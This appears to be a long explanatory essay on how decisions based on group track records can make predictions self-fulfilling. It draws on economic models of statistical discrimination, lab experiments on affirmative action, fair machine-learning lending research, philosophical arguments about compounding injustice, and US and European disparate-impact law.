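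The managers don't seem to have been openly hostile. In a telephone survey, minority cashiers didn't say that biased managers disliked them or gave them worse registers or break times. Biased managers were less likely to assign them to cleaning, the least popular task. Glover and colleagues suggest that these managers interacted less with minority cashiers, who then made less effort. Minority cashiers were about 1.5 percentage points less likely to remember a manager whose bias was one standard deviation higher. Cashiers in general scanned 1.5 more items per minute when working with a manager they later remembered.

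Only half of the cashiers contacted answered the survey, and memory is an indirect measure of contact. Cashiers may also be more likely to remember managers they worked well for. But the explanation fits several other findings. Minority cashiers were no more likely to leave early under a biased manager, but they were less likely to stay late, which often depended on the manager asking them to. The effects were also concentrated in stores with few minority workers, where a manager could more easily avoid them.

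Two other explanations seem less likely. The first is that minority cashiers saved their effort for days with managers they preferred, which wouldn't have hurt their overall performance. But after a day with a more biased manager, they also scanned more slowly for the rest of the week. The second is that managers became biased because minority cashiers had worked badly for them. This is possible in principle, because the managers took the test about 17 months after the period studied. But 85% of them had been at their store for over ten years, and a few new cashiers are unlikely to have changed their attitudes much.

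The chain's overall records gave no hint of any of this. Minority and majority cashiers performed about equally well on average, and stores could see no general decline under biased managers. The difference appeared only when Glover and colleagues separated the days by manager. They estimated how many customers each cashier served in a day:

| Days | Majority cashiers | Minority cashiers |
|---|---|---|
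| All | 162 | 165 |
| With unbiased managers | 162 | 176 |
| With biased managers | 162 | 164 |

The figures for unbiased managers come from only about 300 of the 3,086 working days in this comparison. They support the finding on speed better than the one on absence. Under unbiased managers, minority cashiers missed about half as many shifts as majority cashiers, but this was mainly because majority cashiers missed more than usual.

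Glover and colleagues suggest that the chain held minority applicants to a higher hiring standard because it expected them to perform less well. In the survey, 16% of minority cashiers had more than a high-school education, compared with 5% of majority cashiers. If minority cashiers were better qualified but worked under worse conditions, that would explain why the two groups had equal averages in the chain's records. Had the chain hired both groups by the same standard, minority cashiers would have had worse records because of how their managers behaved, and the chain could have cited those records as a reason to hire fewer of them.

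The study doesn't document this last step, because Glover and colleagues had no data on who received a longer contract. Also, the bias test measured how readily managers associated names with words, not what they predicted about particular cashiers. The study is still good evidence that a decision-maker's attitude to a group can lower the group's performance, even when everyone does the same job for the same hourly pay.

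### How much of a gap the decision explains

A decision can affect outcomes without being the main reason for a difference between groups. Suppose judges detain 50% of defendants from group S and 30% of those from group T. If detention raises the chance of conviction by 6.2 percentage points, the extra detention adds only about 1.2 points to group S's conviction rate. If the two groups' conviction rates differed by 10 points, other causes would have to account for most of the gap.

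The same applies to the lender whose 200 borrowers from S had 30 defaults, while its 200 borrowers from T had 12. If the two groups were equally reliable but the lender charged S more interest, the extra interest would have to raise S's default rate from 6% to 15% to explain the whole gap. An increase to 7.5% would explain only three of the 18 extra defaults. The lender's decision would have harmed three people, but its managers would still be right that S had more defaults for other reasons. Whether a correct prediction would justify turning away more of S's applicants is a separate question.

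A small effect can stay small after retraining. In the two-group version of Perdomo and colleagues' coin example, retraining eventually multiplies the original gap by 1/(1 − ε). If ε were 0.1 instead of 0.3, the 20-point gap would grow only to about 22 points. The danger is much greater when a small difference in scores leads to a large difference in treatment, as when forecasts of 45% and 55% determine who receives training.

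## How decisions change a group's later qualifications

Qualifications usually take time and money to acquire, and members of a group that expects rejection have less reason to acquire them. An employer may then correctly find that fewer members of the group are qualified. This effect contradicts the track-record argument's assumption that a group's qualifications don't depend on how others have treated it or on the treatment it expects.

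### Phelps's and Arrow's explanations

Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, trace the study of statistical discrimination to Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow. Economists often cite Phelps and Arrow together, although the two explained the gap between groups differently.

In Phelps's version, an employer combines a worker's test score with the average for the worker's group. Its best estimate of the worker's skill q is

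E(q | θ) = wθ + (1 − w)μ, with w = σ² / (σ² + σ_ε²),

where θ is the test score, μ the group's average skill, σ² the variance of skill within the group and σ_ε² the variance of the test's errors. Suppose w is 0.5 and the average is 60 in T and 50 in S. Two applicants who both score 70 then get estimates of 65 and 60. This isn't a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the averages really differ and the model takes that difference as given.

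Phelps also considered groups with equal averages but a test that is less reliable for S. The employer then gives less weight, w, to S's scores, so it underrates high scorers in S and overrates low scorers in S. Lundberg and Startz later let workers choose how much to invest in their skills. In their model, investment is proportional to w, so if w is 0.8 for T and 0.5 for S, members of S invest 37.5% less than members of T. The less reliable test therefore creates a real gap in skill, even without a belief that S is less skilled.

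In Arrow's model, employers' beliefs about a group can be self-fulfilling. An employer pays a cost r to find out whether someone in a skilled job has the skill, and competition between employers removes all profit. If a skilled worker produces f and employers believe that a share π of a group is skilled, the group's skilled wage is f − r/π. With f = 100 and r = 10, the wage is 87.5 for a group believed to be 80% skilled and 75 for one believed to be 40% skilled. The lower wage gives the second group less reason to learn the skill, which can keep its skilled share at 40%. Fang and Moro note that the details are flawed, because unskilled workers earn nothing in the skilled job once tested and so would have no reason to accept it.

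### Two identical groups, two outcomes

Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, turned Arrow's idea into a more complete model. It has many employers and two groups of workers with the same abilities:

1. Each worker has a cost c of becoming qualified, which might mean studying harder at school, and decides whether to pay it. G(c) is the share of people whose cost is c or less, and it is the same in both groups.
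2. The worker meets an employer at random. The employer sees the worker's group and a test result θ, but not whether the worker is qualified. Qualified workers tend to get higher results.
3. The employer gives the worker either a simple job or a better one. In the better job, a qualified worker earns the employer x_q and an unqualified one costs it x_u. The worker gains ω from the better job in both cases.

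If the employer believes that a share π of the group is qualified, the chance that a worker with result θ is qualified is

p = πf_q(θ) / [πf_q(θ) + (1 − π)f_u(θ)],

where f_q and f_u describe how likely each result is for qualified and unqualified workers. The employer offers the better job if p·x_q ≥ (1 − p)·x_u. In practice it sets a cut-off k for each group, and the worse its opinion of the group, the higher the cut-off.

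Becoming qualified raises a worker's chance of the better job by F_u(k) − F_q(k), where F_u(k) and F_q(k) are the chances that an unqualified and a qualified worker fall below the cut-off. Workers pay the cost if it is no more than ω times that difference. The model is in equilibrium when

π = G(ω[F_u(k(π)) − F_q(k(π))]).

This means the employer sets a cut-off based on its belief, and that cut-off leads exactly the expected share of people to qualify. If several values of π satisfy the equation, groups S and T can settle at different values.

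Coate and Loury illustrate this with a test whose result is pass, unclear or fail. Workers' costs of qualifying are spread evenly between $0 and $10,000, and the better job is worth an extra $10,000 to a worker. Qualified workers pass 40% of the time and otherwise get an unclear result. Unqualified workers get an unclear result 20% of the time and otherwise fail. The employer gains $10,000 from a qualified worker in the better job and loses $30,000 from an unqualified one, so it gives a worker that job only if it is at least 75% sure the worker is qualified.

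| | T | S |
|---|---|---|
| Share that employers believe is qualified | 80% | 40% |
| Chance that someone with an unclear result is qualified | 92% | 67% |
| Employers' response to an unclear result | Accept | Reject |
| Expected gain from qualifying | $8,000 | $4,000 |
| Share who qualify | 80% | 40% |
| Workers in the better job, per 100 | 84 | 16 |
| Qualified workers among them | 80 | 16 |

Employers' beliefs about both groups are accurate, but no inherent difference between the groups explains the gap. If employers believed that more than half of S was qualified, they would accept its members with unclear results, the gain from qualifying would rise to $8,000, and 80% of S would qualify.

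Because employers hold S to a higher standard, all 16 of its hires are qualified, compared with 95% of T's. Employers instead learn from the test that S is less qualified as a group, because 48 in every 100 members of S fail it, compared with 16 in every 100 members of T.

Employers lose too, making $160,000 from every 100 workers in S compared with $680,000 from every 100 in T. But no single employer can fix the problem by lowering its cut-off, because workers decide whether to qualify before they know which employer they will meet. Coate and Loury note that a firm whose workers acquire skills after joining is better placed, since it could try different promotion standards and see how people respond.

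The model explains how a gap can last but not how it began. Fang and Moro write that most theories of this kind attribute the origin of the different beliefs to history.

### How a quota can preserve the stereotype

Statistical parity requires employers to give the better job to the same share of each group. Coate and Loury show that a regulator who imposes this rule can either end the stereotype or make it worse.

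Suppose S makes up 10% of the workforce in the example. Employers could comply by rejecting people from T, but T is so large that this would cost them more than accepting people from S who failed the test. They therefore keep giving the better job to 84% of T, and raise the share for S to 84% by accepting everyone who passes or gets an unclear result and two thirds of those who fail. People in S now have a good chance of getting the better job without qualifying, so the share who qualify falls from 40% to 27%, then to 22%, and settles at 20%. By then employers are accepting three quarters of those in S who fail, and qualifying is worth only $2,000 to someone in S.

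Coate and Loury call this a "patronizing" equilibrium. It also gives S a much worse track record than T, because only 24% of S's members in the better job are qualified, compared with 95% of T's. If the regulator ended the quota, employers would go back to rejecting members of S whose results are unclear.

The outcome is different if the better job is worth only $6,000 more to workers and an unqualified worker costs the employer $15,000. Without a quota, 48% of T and 24% of S qualify. Under the quota, the share of S who qualify rises to 33%, then 37%, and keeps moving towards 48%. Once it passes a third, employers will accept unclear results from S voluntarily, so the regulator can end the quota.

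A higher cut-off directly rejects more people, but it can also encourage more people to qualify. Coate and Loury prove that if the direct effect is always larger, a quota must end the stereotype, because equal shares in the better job then require equal cut-offs, which lead to equal qualifications. As a rough guide, they suggest that the direct effect is always larger when the test isn't very informative, or when qualifying doesn't pay for the average worker even at the best possible cut-off. In the example, qualifying costs $5,000 on average. It is worth at most $8,000 in the first version and $4,800 in the second, so only in the second does it never pay for the average worker.

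Requiring the same cut-off for both groups would avoid the problem, but Coate and Loury rule this out because the regulator would have to see everything the employer knows about each worker. They generally prefer to pay members of S who get the better job. In the first version of the example, an extra $3,000 would raise the gain from qualifying to $5,200, so 52% of S would qualify and employers would begin to accept unclear results. The payments could then stop, and 80% of S would still qualify. Paying employers to promote members of S is riskier because, like a quota, it encourages them to lower the cut-off. But if employers give nobody from S the better job, a bonus for getting it achieves nothing, and a quota may be the only way to make progress.

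The patronizing result depends on unqualified workers gaining as much from the better job as qualified ones. If employers could dismiss people who performed badly, or pay them less, members of S would still have a reason to become qualified under a quota.

The outcome also depends on whether wages are fixed. Fang and Moro describe a model by Moro and Norman in which employers compete on wages and need workers for both skilled and simple jobs. When more of T qualifies, skilled labour becomes less scarce and S has less reason to qualify, so the groups may specialise in different jobs. An improvement in everyone's expectations then isn't enough for S to catch up, and T may lose if S does. A quota can also lower the wages of S's members in the simple job, so it may hurt the people it is meant to help.

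### Green and purple workers

Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2018), in *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, tested whether a gap between groups would outlast its original cause. In 15 sessions, 268 people played either firms or workers, and each worker kept the same colour, green or purple, throughout. In every round, a worker decided whether to pay for training while a firm, seeing only the worker's colour, decided whether to hire them. Workers gained from training only if they were hired, and firms gained from hiring only if the worker had trained.

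For the first ten rounds, training cost green workers 200 tokens and purple workers 600, so purple workers always did better without it. The researchers then made the cost 200 for everyone. Over the next ten rounds, 86% of green workers trained but only 61% of purple workers did, and firms hired 87% of green workers and 57% of purple workers. Hiring was worthwhile for a firm only if there was at least a two in three chance that the worker had trained, so firms that avoided purple workers were responding sensibly to what purple workers did.

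Next, the researchers paid firms a subsidy for hiring purple workers, then removed it. They varied the subsidy's size and duration. They analysed the 12 sessions in which a clear gap had appeared, and including the other three sessions didn't change the conclusions.

| Subsidy | Hired during subsidy (green, purple) | Hired afterwards (green, purple) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens for 10 rounds | 73%, 70% | 72%, 42% |
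| 900 tokens for 10 rounds | 83%, 86% | 93%, 47% |
| 200 tokens for 20 rounds | 90%, 98% | 94%, 76% |

The subsidies narrowed the gap while they lasted, but most of it returned when they ended. Even a subsidy of 900 tokens, which made hiring a purple worker profitable whatever the worker did, had little lasting effect. The longer subsidy had a more lasting effect, although a gap remained.

Dianat and colleagues also asked firms how likely each worker was to have trained. The answers about purple workers barely changed when the subsidy began or ended. With a subsidy of 200 tokens, only an even chance that the worker had trained was needed to justify hiring, so a firm could have good reason to hire with the subsidy and refuse without it, even if its belief about the worker stayed the same.

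These beliefs may have persisted partly because players saw each colour's average training and hiring rates over all earlier rounds, including those in which training had cost purple workers more. A longer subsidy added more good rounds to that average. Firms knew nothing about individual workers except their colour, so the experiment probably exaggerates how much employers who can use tests and CVs would rely on group membership.

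The experiment couldn't produce a patronizing equilibrium, because workers certain of being hired earned 200 tokens more by training. Kidd, Carlin and Pot's *Experimenting with Affirmative Action* (2008) stayed closer to Coate and Loury's model and tested whether the stereotype would end or persist. Dianat and colleagues report that a computer played the firms there and that workers trained more than the theory predicted. They also describe a similar experiment by Feltovich, Gangadharan and Kidd, in which workers trained more after affirmative action ended than while it was in force. Those workers had less reason to train when they expected a job anyway. Whether affirmative action raised or lowered qualifications thus depended on whether workers sure of being hired still gained by training.

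### Loans that lower credit scores

Accepting more people can also harm a group's qualifications directly. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied a lender whose borrowers gain credit score when they repay and lose it when they default. If ρ(x) is the chance that someone with score x repays, a loan changes that person's score on average by

Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x)),

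where c₊ is the gain from repaying and c₋, a negative number, is the change after a default. The change in the group's average score is

Δμ = Σ g(x)τ(x)Δ(x),

where g(x) is the share of the group with score x and τ(x) is the share of those people who get a loan. Liu and colleagues distinguish three regimes: improvement (Δμ > 0), stagnation (Δμ = 0) and decline (Δμ < 0), which they also call active harm. A policy causes "relative harm" if the group does worse than it would under a lender that only maximised profit.

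One lending simulation assumes that repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score and defaulting removes 150. A loan therefore raises the score on average if the chance of repayment is above 67%. A lender that loses four times as much from a default as it earns from a repaid loan needs a chance of at least 80% to break even. It will refuse applicants between 67% and 80%, even though loans would raise their scores on average, but it won't make loans that lower scores on average.

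Suppose group S has 100 members, of whom 20 have a 90% chance of repaying a loan, 20 have a 75% chance and 60 have a 50% chance. The lender always lends first to the applicants most likely to repay.

| Loans to S | Change in S's average score | Regime |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (maximum profit) | +10.5 | Improvement |
| 40 | +14.3 | Improvement, the largest possible |
| 60 | +6.8 | Improvement, but relative harm |
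| 78 | 0 | Stagnation |
| 90 | −4.5 | Decline |

If the lender would approve 90% of T, statistical parity could push its approval rate for S well above 78%. The danger is greatest when S is small, because the lender would rather accept some losses on S than refuse many profitable customers from T. The next applicants from S would then have lower scores, reflecting real defaults.

Equal opportunity, which requires that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to, can also lead to any of the three regimes. It can even make the lender approve fewer people from S than it would if it were only maximizing profit.

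For the simulation, Liu and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 to estimate the distributions for Black and white people. When a default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned, parity lowered the Black group's average score. Equal opportunity and profit maximisation had similar effects, and neither lowered it. When a default cost ten times as much, the lender was more cautious and none of the policies lowered the average. The scores were real, but the researchers assumed how many points borrowers would gain by repaying or lose by defaulting, and didn't follow any borrowers after a loan.

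Liu and colleagues also assume that a refusal leaves a person's score unchanged. If each refusal in the example instead lowered the person's score by 40 points, perhaps because people turned to worse lenders, approving everyone would lower S's average by 8.3 points, less than the 9.8-point drop from approving only the best 40. Parity is also more likely to help if the lender underestimates S's scores, since the lender would otherwise lend too little to S.

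One proposed alternative to both fairness rules is to raise group S's average score as much as possible while limiting the lender's loss of profit. If the lender in the example accepted half its usual profit from S, it would make 40 loans. The lender would need to know how loans affect different borrowers, which it can't learn from repayment records alone if refusals also affect them.

### When acceptance always helps

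Paaßen, Bunge and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic fairness*, reach the opposite conclusion about parity because they assume that acceptance always benefits a group. In their model, a group's average qualification changes according to

next average = (1 − α) × current average + β × acceptance rate.

Each group loses a share α of its qualifications in each round, and β measures how much acceptances add. An institution judges qualifications without error and accepts the 50 most qualified people from a protected group of 100 and another group of 200. With α = 0.5 and β = 5, even a slight initial advantage for the larger group grows until its average qualification reaches 2.5 and the protected group's falls to 0. If the institution instead accepts the same proportion of each group, both averages settle at 1.67.

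In this model, parity only redistributes the gains, since the average over all 300 people is 1.67 with or without it. Acceptance can't harm anyone in the model, whereas Liu and colleagues' borrowers are harmed if they default. A job that teaches skills to everyone who holds it may fit this model better than a loan that some borrowers can't afford. Paaßen and colleagues say that their model isn't necessarily realistic and shows only that such cases can exist.

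According to Liu and colleagues, Lily Hu and Yiling Chen proposed in 2018 that employers be required to satisfy parity only in a temporary labour market, and proved that this can produce a lasting and equitable outcome in the permanent one. This limit might avoid Coate and Loury's problem if employers could still be selective about permanent jobs, because workers would then have a reason to build up their skills.

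Later researchers have tried to design systems that account for delayed effects. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) describes methods that learn from past data, estimate a decision's delayed impact from what happens next, and use that estimate to choose later decisions. In *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022) present ELF, an algorithm that lets users set the maximum acceptable probability of it returning a model with unfair long-term effects.

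Most such methods assume that the decision-maker eventually sees everyone's outcome. Valdrighi and colleagues drop that assumption in their 2026 work on selective labels. Their algorithm predicts the outcomes of rejected people, giving extra weight to accepted people who resemble them, and encourages exploration to improve those predictions. In partly simulated environments, it was about as fair as a system given every outcome.

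However, their model assumes that people with the same characteristics in the same group always have the same chance of a good outcome. This is not true of Coate and Loury's workers. In the first quota example, a member of S with an unclear result has a 67% chance of being qualified before the quota and 43% after it, because fewer people in S now find it worthwhile to qualify.

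## Whether an accurate prediction justifies unequal treatment

Suppose the lender has confirmed that it chose borrowers from S and T by the same standard, gave them the same terms and recorded their outcomes in the same way. Suppose also that 15% of those from S defaulted, compared with 6% of those from T. The lender then has good reason to expect the same default rates among next year's applicants. The track-record argument still depends on its last premise, that a real difference in outcomes justifies approving fewer people from S.

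The answer may depend on why the difference exists. Three lenders could have the same figures but different histories:

- **The overcharger** caused the difference. For years it charged members of S more interest than equally reliable members of T, and the payments used up their savings. It now offers everyone the same terms, but people from S are more likely to default on them.
- **The newcomer** has just opened in an area where other lenders treated S in this way.
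- **The flood lender** is also new. Members of S lost their savings when a flood hit the district where most of them live, and nobody was to blame.

### Reasons to rely on the record

The newcomer and the flood lender did nothing to make members of S riskier borrowers, so it seems unfair to make either of them pay for the extra risk. The overcharger can't use this defence because it helped create that risk.

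Ignoring the difference also costs other people money. If each default costs a lender $5,000, the 18 extra defaults among 200 borrowers from S cost $90,000, or $225 for each of its 400 borrowers. If the lender spreads this cost evenly, borrowers from T pay for a risk they don't pose, and a competitor that prices by group can offer them cheaper loans. All three lenders face this cost, although the overcharger would be charging its customers for the effects of its own past conduct.

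A refusal may also protect the person refused. Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, imagines a bank that relaxes its mortgage criteria to reach more Black applicants. If many of the new borrowers then lose their homes or go bankrupt, they may be worse off than they would have been without the loans. Eidelson thinks there are urgent reasons to reduce racial inequality, but accepts that in this case those reasons would favour keeping the original criteria.

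This is a good reason to refuse people who are very likely to default, but a weaker reason to refuse typical applicants from S, 85% of whom would repay. Refusing them would benefit the group overall only if a default did nearly six times as much harm as a repaid loan did good. The lender may also have better options than refusal. Mitchell and colleagues point out that studies of fair lending often consider only whether to grant a loan, though a lender could also offer a longer one at lower interest.

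### Compounding an earlier injustice

Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, distinguishes two ways in which injustice affects data. It can make the data inaccurate, as when biased managers give women lower ratings than their work deserves, a problem that better measurement solves. It can also cause disadvantages that the data record accurately, as when discrimination has left people with less money or fewer skills, and better measurement does not solve this problem.

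Hellman proposes a duty not to compound injustice. Someone compounds an injustice if they treat it or its immediate effects as a reason to act, and doing so makes the harm worse. In one of Hellman's examples, a life insurer charges a woman more because her partner has abused her. Abuse victims are more likely to die during the policy, but the higher premium adds a financial harm to the physical one. In another example, an employer turns down an applicant whose underfunded school left her without the skills for the job.

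Other reasons can outweigh this duty. Hellman believes it is strong enough to settle the insurance case, but accepts that in hiring and lending it may help only people who narrowly miss the standard. A lender that normally refuses anyone with more than a 10% risk of default might accept a victim of discrimination at 11% but not at 30%. Hellman also recognises that an insurer acting alone could lose customers to less scrupulous rivals, so a law binding every insurer may be necessary. By one count Hellman cites, 42 American states prohibit at least some kinds of insurance discrimination against victims of domestic violence.

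A lender may still compound injustice after changing the data it uses. Hellman describes Darnell, a Black man whose pay is low because employers discriminated against him. To be fairer, a lender stops using income and instead uses credit history, health and marital status, which a machine learning system has identified as predictors. But low pay and discrimination may have damaged Darnell's credit and health and made him less likely to marry, so the new system can still disadvantage him because of the same injustice.

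By this standard, the newcomer compounds an injustice when it refuses people because other lenders used up their savings. The overcharger does too, and it has a separate duty to make amends for its own wrong. The flood lender compounds only a misfortune. Hellman is less confident that lenders have a duty to avoid this, but doesn't rule it out. Lenders will rarely know an applicant's whole history, so Hellman says they should act on the best evidence they have and give the duty more weight the more likely it is that injustice caused the disadvantage.

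Eidelson objects that a lender in the newcomer's position isn't using the injustice. Suppose a state gives prisoners a personality test before deciding on early release, and one man's result is worse because he was abused as a child. The state cares only about his tendency to violence, and would give the same test in a world without child abuse. Eidelson thinks the state owes him what it owes anyone else who is equally badly off, equally responsible for their situation and equally dangerous. Similarly, the newcomer would want to know about applicants' savings even if nobody had ever discriminated. In a published reply that Eidelson quotes, Hellman still sees a wrong in such cases and suggests that she and Eidelson may simply have different intuitions.

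This objection is a better defence of a lender that looks at savings than of one that looks at group membership. Under the track-record argument, a lender would approve fewer people because they belong to S, and in the newcomer's area, membership of S predicts default only because of how other lenders behaved. Eidelson accepts that someone who profits from an unjust pattern in this way can reasonably seem to find the pattern acceptable. This can be objectionable even if the person refused has suffered no earlier injustice. Eidelson's example is a wealthy recent immigrant from Africa who loses an opportunity because of a generalisation about Black candidates.

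### Harm to people who are already worse off

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, a Danish political theorist, doesn't object to every decision based on group statistics. In Aarhus University's *When algorithms discriminate*, he says it is probably no problem for police to spend more on preventing violence among young men than among elderly women. He is more troubled by employers who prefer men because women, on average, take longer parental leave.

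Hellman's duty seems to explain what is wrong with relying on statistics that discrimination produced. Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World* that at least some of the appeal of Hellman's duty comes from a different duty. Eidelson cites a manuscript in which Lippert-Rasmussen contrasts Hellman's duty with one "not to cause additional harms to the unjustly worse off".

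For example, discrimination might have left two applicants to the newcomer with unfairly low pay. One has a poor credit record because her pay didn't cover her bills, and the other because he forgot to pay his. Hellman's duty gives the newcomer a reason to help only her, because only her credit record is an effect of the injustice. A duty not to add to the burdens of people who are unjustly badly off gives the newcomer a reason to help both.

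The broader duty applies equally to the overcharger and the newcomer, because it depends on how badly off the applicants are, not on who made them so. The overcharger's special responsibility must therefore have another basis. The duty covers the flood lender's applicants, whose losses were nobody's fault, only if it extends to everyone who is worse off through no fault of their own.

Eidelson accepts this extended concern but doubts that it can justify much of discrimination law. The concern is not specific to race or sex, because a rule that excludes people with little education also harms people who are already worse off. Lending to borderline applicants from S may also be a poor way to help those in greatest need, who rarely come close to qualifying. A lender that cared only about the worst-off might do more good by following its forecasts and giving the money it saved to the worst-off.

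### Inequality that follows a pattern

Eidelson's own argument is that a practice which strengthens inequality by race or sex does future harm even if every forecast is accurate. Such inequality leads people to treat group membership as a sign of ability, and members of the group adapt to the treatment they expect. In Coate and Loury's model, for example, workers don't train because employers won't hire them. Where people live and socialise mainly within their own group, each person's losses also reduce the opportunities of the others.

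Accurate forecasts can exclude more of a disadvantaged group than its actual results would justify. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and the lender knows only whether they have a permanent job. In both groups, 98% of people with permanent jobs would repay, and 78% of those without would. The lender approves everyone with a permanent job.

| | T | S |
|---|---|---|
| Have permanent jobs, so get loans | 800 | 350 |
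| Would repay | 940 | 850 |
| Would repay and get loans | 784 | 343 |
| Share of those who would repay who get loans | 83% | 40% |

The forecasts are equally accurate for both groups, but people from S who would repay are half as likely to get a loan as those from T. These S applicants make up 47% of applicants who would repay but only 30% of those approved. Eidelson explains that members of a disadvantaged group who would succeed tend to have less in common with other successful people, so their success is harder to predict.

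All three lenders have the same reason to avoid strengthening the pattern. Eidelson says the case for reducing racial inequality would be just as strong if the inequality had come about innocently, so his argument also applies to the flood lender if S is a group whose disadvantages tend to reinforce one another.

But the argument does little to establish what a lender owes the particular person it refuses. Eidelson acknowledges that, on this view, people have rights against discrimination because helping them improves the pattern, not because they have suffered a worse wrong than others. If the overcharger took someone's savings, that person would have no stronger claim on it than a member of S it had never met. That seems wrong, which suggests that Eidelson's concern for the future can't entirely replace Hellman's concern for the past.

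### A fault in the prediction itself

*Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* criticises predictions that make themselves true, whether or not the results are harmful. It focuses on the "process mistake", which means treating something as independent of one's own activities when those activities affect it.

In one example, two police captains receive forecasts of where crime will be high, but a software fault has made the forecasts essentially random. The first captain sends extra officers to those places, where they record extra crime. The second uses the forecasts only to share out the difficult patrols, without changing how many officers go to each place. At the end of the month, the second captain finds that the forecasts were wrong and can look for the fault, while the first trusts them more than before. The first captain's trust would have grown in the same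 way if she had originally trusted the forecasts out of prejudice.

Process mistakes also make it hard to hold anyone responsible. If the lender's high charges caused the defaults it predicted, its analysts can say they only made forecasts, and its loan officers can say they only acted on those forecasts. The legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, whom the article quotes, object that credit scores can end up "creating the financial distress they claim merely to indicate" and so need a moral justification.

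This criticism applies best to the overcharger, but only while the overcharger is unaware of what it did. Once it knows, it is no longer making a process mistake, but members of S still have no savings and it still has to decide whom to approve. The newcomer and the flood lender did not contribute to the original difference. They could make a process mistake later if their refusals kept members of S poor and they treated that poverty as a fact about S.

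The same fault can occur in predictions that help people. In a 1968 experiment, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson told teachers that certain pupils were about to make unusual progress. They had picked the pupils at random, but those pupils later showed larger gains in IQ than their classmates. The teachers made a process mistake by not realising that their own behaviour could affect the pupils' progress, but the pupils they helped had little to complain about. Identifying a process mistake therefore shows that a lender can't use its forecast as an excuse, but it doesn't show whom the lender should lend to. *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* (Khosrowi, 2025) argues that systems that make such predictions create new responsibilities for developers, regulators and the organisations that use the systems, and that fairness researchers have so far given these responsibilities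 little attention.

### Job-related tests in US law

Hellman notes that US law almost always forbids "disparate treatment", such as a lender or employer openly treating people differently because of their race or sex, even when group membership accurately predicts something relevant. But enforcement is patchy. Starr (2023) argues that some race-specific practices in American health care and law, including adjustments to test scores, conflict with clearly established doctrine, yet courts haven't struck them down and often nobody has challenged them.

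A bad record can also affect decisions through a rule that doesn't mention the group, such as a requirement to pass a test. US law calls it disparate impact when a neutral rule disproportionately excludes a protected group. In employment, the Supreme Court recognised such claims in 1971, and Congress wrote them into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991. A case has up to three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice disproportionately excludes the group.
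2. The employer must show that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity".
3. If it does, the applicant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the employer's purpose and that it refuses to adopt.

An employer can use a validation study to show that a test is job-related. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies issued in 1978, describe several kinds. In one, the employer compares the test results of people it has already hired with their performance at work. Under the guidelines, a link that is statistically significant at the 5% level generally counts as evidence that the two are related.

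A distorted record could pass such a study. Suppose an employer hired 100 people from T by choosing carefully and 100 from S at random. Although the two groups of applicants were equally qualified, 90 of the hires from T succeeded and only 48 from S, the same rates as in the earlier hiring example. The employer now gives all 200 a test of vocabulary that is common in T's schools but unrelated to the job.

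| | Passed the test | Of whom succeeded | Failed the test | Of whom succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 80 | 72 (90%) | 20 | 18 (90%) |
| S | 25 | 12 (48%) | 75 | 36 (48%) |
| Everyone | 105 | 84 (80%) | 95 | 54 (57%) |

Within each group, people who passed did no better than people who failed. Across the whole workforce, 80% of those who passed succeeded, compared with 57% of those who failed, and a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. The test seems to predict success only because it indicates which group people belong to, and the groups' success rates differ only because of how the employer chose their members. If applicants' results are similar to the workforce's, the employer will reject three quarters of those from S and can cite the study to justify doing so.

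The guidelines' safeguards may not catch the problem. Under the guidelines, employers should check performance measures for anything that would unfairly alter a group's results, but here the measurements are correct. Employers should also investigate whether a test is unfair to a group that scores lower. However, the guidelines mainly address groups whose lower scores don't correspond to worse performance, and S's workers both scored lower and performed worse. An expert who compared people within each group would notice the fault, but the employer couldn't fix it by lowering the pass mark for S alone, because the 1991 law forbids different pass marks by race or sex.

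If the overcharger, the newcomer and the flood lender faced the same test, an accurate study would help each of them equally, because it shows whether a requirement predicts performance, not why groups differ. But Hellman argues in *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* that some disparate impact is wrong because it compounds injustice. On that view, a court should weigh the business's need against the harm to people who have already suffered injustice. Eidelson distinguishes a weaker rule, which requires only that a practice actually serve the business's ordinary goals, from a stronger one, which also requires the benefit to be large enough to justify the harm. An accurate forecast does much to satisfy the weaker rule, but not the stronger one.

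By early 2026, US federal agencies had largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact rules. In April 2025, President Trump ordered them to give such enforcement low priority in Executive Order 14281. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles complaints against employers, moved to close its remaining disparate-impact complaints by the end of September. In December, the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal funds. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved to drop the standard from its lending rules in November 2025, and the Department of Housing and Urban Development did the same for its housing rules in January 2026.

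But agencies can't repeal a statute. Title VII still contains the employment rule, so workers can bring their own lawsuits. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act itself allows disparate-impact claims. States can also enforce their own laws, as Massachusetts did in 2025 when it settled with the student lender Earnest.

### Objective justification in Europe

European law calls disparate impact "indirect discrimination". The European Court of Human Rights doesn't require proof of intent, as Zuiderveen Borgesius explains, but it accepts an "objective and reasonable" justification as a defence. The practice must have a legitimate aim, and the means must be reasonably proportionate to that aim.

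Proportionality is closer to Eidelson's stronger rule. Avoiding defaults is a legitimate aim for any of the three lenders, and an accurate record is evidence that refusing more people from S would help achieve it. A court could still decide that saving $225 per borrower doesn't justify turning away a group in which 85% of people would repay, particularly if the lender could have offered cheaper loans instead. It could also consider that the lender had caused the difference, because the outcome depends on all the circumstances.

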